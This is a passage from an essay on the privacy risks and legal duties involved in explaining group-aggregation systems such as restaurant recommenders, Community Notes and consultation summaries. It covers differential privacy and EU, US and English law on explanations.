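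Membership inference can also work without a trained model. Shokri and colleagues cite a successful attack on aggregated genetic data, and a similar attack is possible on average ratings. Suppose *n* people rate *k* items, the operator publishes the average for each item, and an attacker knows the target's ratings and the averages in the wider population. For each item, the attacker multiplies the target's deviation from the population average by the group's deviation from it, then adds up the products. If the target is in the group, their ratings have pulled the group's averages slightly towards them, so the sum tends to be positive. If opinions on different items are independent, a member's sum will on average be about √(*k*/*n*) standard deviations above the sum expected for an outsider.

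For 10,000 residents who rate 30 projects, √(*k*/*n*) is about 0.05, which is far too small to notice. For an assembly of 100 people who rate 900 statements, it is 3, which is strong evidence that the target took part. Real opinions are correlated, so the attack would be weaker in practice, but averages may still reveal who took part, especially when a small group answers many questions.

In consultations, the more obvious risk comes from quotations. Shokri and colleagues also studied explanations that show the training records with the most influence on a prediction. These explanations directly reveal that those records were in the training data. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so minorities' data are at high risk. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, likewise warns that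 explanations by example are easy to understand but can breach privacy when they show real data.

Quotations in a consultation summary explain by example, but they can reveal who wrote them. "As the only pharmacist on the island, I could not comply" identifies its author without a name. A fair summary should include unusual views, but readers can trace these to a person most easily. Paraphrasing would protect the pharmacist, but readers could no longer compare the text with the original response. The operator can ask respondents in advance whether it may quote them, and can remove identifying details that don't affect the point.

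### Sharing less

In the first chatbot experiment by Najafian and colleagues, many participants chose to disclose some information rather than everything or nothing. A group recommender could similarly let members share whether they like a restaurant without giving their exact rating.

Letting each member choose whether to share their ratings doesn't work well when the operator also publishes totals. If four members of a group of five share their ratings and the fifth refuses, any reader can subtract the four members' ratings from the totals to find the fifth's. To prevent this, the operator would have to withhold the totals unless all five agree to share, or publish the totals and keep everyone's ratings private. With the second option, the four could still work out the fifth member's ratings by pooling their own in private.

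Coarser figures can help, but not reliably. Suppose the operator rounds each total to the nearest 5, so that X has 20 and both Y and Z have 15. The other four members then learn nothing about member 5's rating of Y, and only that member 5 did not give X a 5. But they can work out the rating of Z exactly. Its true total must be between 13 and 17, members 1 to 4 gave it 16 points, and the lowest possible rating is 1, so member 5 must have given it a 1. Rounding fails to protect the most sensitive rating in the table and makes Y and Z look tied.

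Coarser dates would not have done much for Netflix subscribers either, since the attack still worked with dates that were two weeks out.

Another compromise is to restrict access. The operator shows the full profile to an auditor who promises to keep it confidential, and publishes only the auditor's findings. For the restaurants, an auditor could recompute the totals and confirm that X won without revealing what member 5 thought. A zero-knowledge proof could replace part of this audit. For public systems, the main drawback is that fewer people can look for problems. An operator that chooses its own auditors may also choose the questions they ask, while researchers with open data can investigate problems the operator would not think of or would prefer to ignore. Giving access to any qualified researcher who accepts the conditions would help, provided that someone other than the operator decides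 who qualifies.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a publication, whatever else they know. The operator usually achieves this by adding random noise to the figures. Smaller values of a parameter called ε (epsilon) give stronger protection. For any two profiles that differ in only one person's data, the probability of publishing any given set of results from one profile must be at most e^ε times the probability of publishing it from the other.

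With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. Suppose the other four members think two versions of member 5's ratings are equally likely. After seeing the published figures, they can be at most 73% sure of either one, even if they pool all their own ratings.

The operator can publish the three restaurant totals with this guarantee as follows.

1. Work out how much one person could change the totals. Someone who changes all three ratings from 1 to 5 adds 4 points to each total, or 12 in all.
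2. Divide this by ε. With ε = 1, the result is 12, which is the scale of the noise.
3. Add a separate random number to each total, drawn from a Laplace distribution with that scale. This distribution has its peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. Its standard deviation is the scale times the square root of 2, or about 17.

The amount of noise depends on what one person can change, not on how many people take part. The table compares our group with a group of 5,000 whose ratings are in the same proportions.

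| | 5 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for X, Z and Y | 20, 17, 15 | 20,000, 17,000, 15,000 |
| X's lead over Z | 3 | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 17 | 17 |
| Chance that Z's published total is higher than X's | 44% | practically zero |

The noise makes no practical difference to the explanation for 5,000 people, but it makes the explanation for five useless. With five people, the published totals would put Z ahead of X almost half the time, and the group would wonder why it was going to X.

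Publishing only the winner doesn't solve the problem for small groups. The guarantee doesn't cover an announcement of the true winner. A standard method, the exponential mechanism, provides the guarantee by choosing the winner at random, with higher totals more likely to be picked. With ε = 1, it would pick X 45% of the time, Z 31% and Y 24%. A group of friends would be better off with the true winner and no totals.

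The noise also makes the explanation harder to check. Readers can't recompute the published totals, and an operator could disguise a deliberate change of a few points as noise. An auditor would need to see the exact totals and verify how the operator generated the random numbers.

The guarantee also weakens with each publication based on the same people's ratings, because the values of ε add up. If the operator publishes ten sets of figures with ε = 1 each, the total is 10 and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 22,000. The operator has to decide in advance how much to publish and divide a fixed total ε among the figures, so a more detailed explanation has more noise in each figure.

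Researchers have looked for ways to reduce this drawback. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Kowald, 2024) describes a recommender that draws on people with similar tastes and reuses the same people where possible, so fewer users need the protection of noise. For trained models, the operator can add the noise during training. Huang and colleagues did this and found that their attacks on explanations became little better than guessing, while the models stayed accurate. They did not test whether the explanations were still as useful.

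In a consultation, noise mostly affects the rarest views. Suppose each response can count towards at most ten themes. Replacing one response could remove it from ten themes and add it to ten others, changing up to 20 counts by one. With ε = 1, the noise then has a scale of 20 and a standard deviation of about 28. A theme that 600 people raised would still stand out, but one that three people raised would be impossible to tell from one that nobody raised. If one of those three has noticed that the proposal is unlawful, the operator should report the point in its own words, without a count or a quotation that could identify that person.

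## What the law requires to be explained

The law already settles some of what an operator must disclose. An operator may owe an explanation to one person about a decision that affects them, or to the public about how a system works or what an authority did with people's comments. The difference matters because an aggregation system usually produces one output for a whole group. When the restaurant group chooses Z, for example, member 5 is outvoted, but the choice is not a decision about member 5 individually.

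### Automated decisions about one person

The best-known individual right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that legislation authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people who face such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences.

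A company can't necessarily avoid these rules by buying a score from someone else and making the formal decision itself. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union in the 2023 SCHUFA case treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the company that received it "draws strongly" on it.

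Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, but not in Articles 15 or 22. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that many scholars also doubted whether such a right would achieve much, because many decisions fall outside the GDPR's rules.

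### The customer who was refused a phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), settled the argument in favour of a right to an explanation. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The score Dun & Bradstreet sent her indicated very good credit, and it told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It claimed that anything further was a trade secret.

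An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty. CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what she should receive. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

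In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and its result. Even if the system is complex, the organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

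The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a plausible account of some other procedure would not comply, even if it helped the reader. The Court also told Dun & Bradstreet that it would have to explain any difference between the real assessment and the "equal weighting" result it had sent CK.

The objection to using formulas as explanations applies to complex ones. A simple formula, such as "the option with the highest total wins", is a good explanation of the additive rule. The equation behind Community Notes, which includes intercepts and factors, would probably not be a sufficient explanation on its own.

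### When the explanation contains other people's data

Austrian law generally denied access to information if it would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that this blanket exclusion breaches the GDPR, which requires the interests to be weighed in each case. An organisation that believes part of an explanation contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

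The second half of the ruling could matter a great deal for aggregation systems, because a full explanation of their output nearly always includes what other people said. A judge could look at all five members' ratings and let one member see only the totals. In a group of five, even totals can reveal how another member rated, so the judge would have to consider what the member seeing them could work out.

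The procedure limits what the person can check. CK's expert listed the information she would need to verify the explanation herself, but the Court did not adopt that list. It pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 lets people see their own data and confirm that it is correct. Where the rest of the information is confidential, CK has to rely on an authority or a judge to check it for her.

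These articles may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws on 21 October 2026. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that one change would let an organisation treat access requests as excessive if it can show an abusive intention, for example when one person sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. The current articles apply until the new law takes effect.

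### The AI Act's right and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the AI Act fills part of the gap left by the word "solely", because it covers decisions that an organisation bases on an AI system's output even if a human makes the final choice. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The right is also limited to high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Systems listed under the annex's critical infrastructure entry are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

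Article 86 has a start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, the main rules on high-risk systems, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. A recital in the Council of the EU's (2026) text attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. Article 86 is outside those sections and was not amended, so on a literal reading people have had the right it grants since August 2026.

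Probably no one can yet use the Article 86 right to an explanation. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed. So has Article 13, which requires the maker of a system to give its users the information they would need to write an explanation, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. The most serious obstacle is Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also amended. Under it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if those systems later change significantly in design. That includes every high-risk system in use in 2026. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring theirs into line.

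An organisation that received a request for an explanation in 2026 would have a strong argument for refusing it. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which exists whether or not the classification rule applies.

### What platforms must tell the public

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of those systems and any options users have to change them. The statement must explain why the system suggests certain information and include at least the most significant criteria, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It must also cover the relative importance of the parameters. Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, published by the law firm, notes that platforms need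 not list every parameter.

Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that this duty applies to more than the very large platforms, though the Act exempts most small companies. The very large platforms must also undergo an independent audit every year and give data to regulators and approved researchers.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the general rule that produces their results, but not any single result. A platform could comply with one paragraph that never changes. A user who wonders why a particular item appeared would learn from it only which factors usually matter.

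### What governments must do with comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires a US federal agency to publish a proposed rule, then accept and consider comments. The agency must then issue a concise statement of the final rule's basis and purpose. It can skip the comments if it has good cause. Courts have inferred a duty to respond to significant comments, and the Supreme Court restated that duty in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). Under *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a comment is significant if it raises a relevant point that, if accepted, would require the agency to change the proposed rule.

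The number of people who make a point does not determine whether it is significant. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan on air pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not adequately answered commenters who asked whether the plan's requirements would still make sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

English law imposes no general duty to consult, but a public body that does consult must do it properly. The usual test comes from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). The body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them enough time. It must then conscientiously take the responses into account.

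This last requirement obliges the authority to consider responses, but not to explain how it dealt with them. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal said that an authority need not publicise every submission it receives. A respondent whose argument fails may therefore never learn how the authority dealt with it, unless a statute requires reasons or someone takes the authority to court. There, the authority has a duty of candour and must explain how it reached its decision.

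### Responses that a language model reads

Neither country's case law on consultation was developed for language models, but some of the principles still apply. Ministers have never had to read every consultation response themselves. In *National Association of Health Stores v Department of Health*, a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister can rely on officials' summaries. But the minister must know enough to consider everything legally essential to the decision.

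On that reasoning, an authority should be responsible for omitting the essential point whether an official or a language model left it out. An American agency should likewise be responsible if it never answers a significant comment because its software filed the comment under the wrong theme.

Official guidance so far concentrates on keeping people involved. The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (February 2025) tells departments to maintain meaningful human control at the right stages, and the review by officials in Consult is one such stage. A department that does this will find it easier to show a court that it considered the responses, but guidance to civil servants gives respondents no right of their own. The judgments above do not settle how many responses a person must read when a model has processed them all.

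Tools that group responses by theme and count them fit these duties poorly, because one response can matter more in law than a theme that thousands of people raised. Summaries also tend to represent unusual views less well. An authority would be safer if officials personally read the responses that fit no theme and any that allege a legal or factual error. A record linking each theme to its responses would help the authority prove what it had considered.

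### A restaurant, a note and a consultation

The table shows how these duties apply to three outputs. The entries for the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act are for operators subject to EU law.

| Duty | Group goes to restaurant Z | X shows a Community Note | Ministry summarises a consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain an automated decision (GDPR, Articles 15 and 22) | No | Doubtful | No |
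| Give people their own data (GDPR, Article 15) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the response is identifiable |
| Explain a decision based on high-risk AI (AI Act, Article 86) | No | Probably not | No |
| Publish the main parameters (Digital Services Act, Article 27) | Only on a public platform | Probably | No |
| Respond to significant comments (US law) | No | No | Yes, for most federal rules |
| Consider responses conscientiously (English law) | No | No | Yes |

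Choosing a restaurant for five people has no legal or similarly significant effect on any of them, so Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. If a member of the group adds up the ratings in a spreadsheet, the rest of the GDPR does not apply either, because it exempts purely personal activities. A company that runs an app for this is not exempt, so each member can ask it for their own ratings, and probably also for any ratings the app has predicted for them.

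Article 27 applies only if the app is an online platform, meaning that it makes information supplied by its users available to the public. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* defines this as making the information available to a potentially unlimited number of third parties. A site with public restaurant reviews meets that definition, but an app used by a private group of five does not. No law obliges the app to tell this group why Z beat Y.

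The same ratings can create a duty to explain if they decide something about one person. Suppose that X, Y and Z are job applicants, the five members are interviewers, and software automatically hires whoever has the most ratings above 3. X is not hired and can demand an explanation. A good explanation would say that three interviewers rated X above 3 and four rated Z above 3. It would add that one more such rating would have tied X with Z, and two more would have put X ahead. This describes the rule applied and how different data would have changed the result, without revealing which interviewer gave which rating. Article 86 probably would not help X, because the AI Act's definition covers systems that infer how to produce their output, and this software only counts ratings. A language model that ranked the applicants would meet that definition.

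No human decides whether X displays a Community Note, so the decision is automated. It is less clear whether the decision affects anyone significantly enough to require an explanation. An author whose post carries a note may lose readers or some reputation, but a court might well find this too slight, or regard the note as a judgement on the post rather than the person. Contributors have a stronger claim to see their own data. The software's estimates of each contributor's generosity and viewpoint look like personal data generated by X, so a contributor in the EU could probably ask for both numbers, which X leaves out of its public files.

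Article 27 probably covers the algorithm, since it determines which information X displays prominently. X publishes the algorithm's code and the ratings, which is much more than the article requires. Under the article, X could withdraw both and describe the algorithm in a few sentences, although approved researchers could still ask for data. The article also does not entitle someone whose note was rejected to learn how close the note came to the threshold.

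In the consultation, a respondent can request a copy of their response and probably the themes the model assigned to it, as long as the ministry can still tell whose response it is. This could reveal that the model misread the response. Article 22 does not cover the policy itself, because a human decides it and it is a general rule. Only consultation law deals with the substance, and it applies to the authority's decision, not to the summary. A ministry could publish a misleading summary and still make a lawful decision if it had properly considered the responses themselves.

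### Should the right extend to collective outcomes?

The case for extending individual rights starts from the Court of Justice's reasoning that people can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. A change to disability benefits can harm someone far more than a refused phone contract, yet a person who answered the benefits consultation doesn't get the explanation that the phone customer does. Also, only participants can spot certain errors, such as a rating that the operator recorded wrongly.

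Individual requests can also add up to evidence about a whole system. Uber drivers have used GDPR requests to defend their rights as workers, according to articles the German news site netzpolitik.org has collected under *Digitaler Omnibus*. Uber's driver ratings are similar to the systems discussed here because each average combines many people's input. The same page describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the planned changes to the GDPR would weaken such rights for employees.

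The Court's reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. It ties the explanation to the right to contest a decision, and an outvoted participant generally has nothing to contest. Member 5, for example, can't demand that the group go to Y. Most of the explanation would be identical for everyone, so publishing it once would be cheaper than sending it to 50,000 respondents on request. If respondents asked for details about one another, a court or authority might have to weigh the privacy interests repeatedly. The Council's proposal on excessive requests would not obviously help, since 50,000 people each asking once is different from one person repeating the same request.

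An explanation may also be the wrong remedy. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a 2026 paper on credit scoring, argues for justification instead and objects to explanations that focus on the algorithm and ignore its social context. Someone who loses income after a consultation probably wants to know why the policy is right, which an accurate account of how a model sorted the responses would not tell them. *Regulating high-reach AI*, a 2024 study of the Digital Services Act, argues that the effect of transparency rules depends largely on the bodies that oversee them. Few participants could check a complicated explanation themselves, whatever rights they had.

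These objections apply mainly to an individual right to the whole explanation. They are much weaker against a person's right to know whether the operator counted their contribution, how the software classified it, and how to correct a mistake. The answers differ from person to person, and giving them need not reveal anything about anyone else. The GDPR already provides part of this right, since it lets people see and correct their own data, but it does not clearly oblige a ministry to tell people whether their response counted towards the result.

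The rule, the totals and the reasons for the decision are the same for everyone, so a duty to publish suits them better. India's statutes make a similar division. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the data protection act gives people a summary of their data and its processing but nothing about a decision, while the Right to Information Act covers the state's "decision-making processes".

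A public duty also needs someone to enforce it, because participants may each have too little at stake to sue. Consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions under the AI Act since July 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A similar power to sue over breaches of consultation or platform rules would let one organisation obtain an explanation on behalf of everyone who took part.
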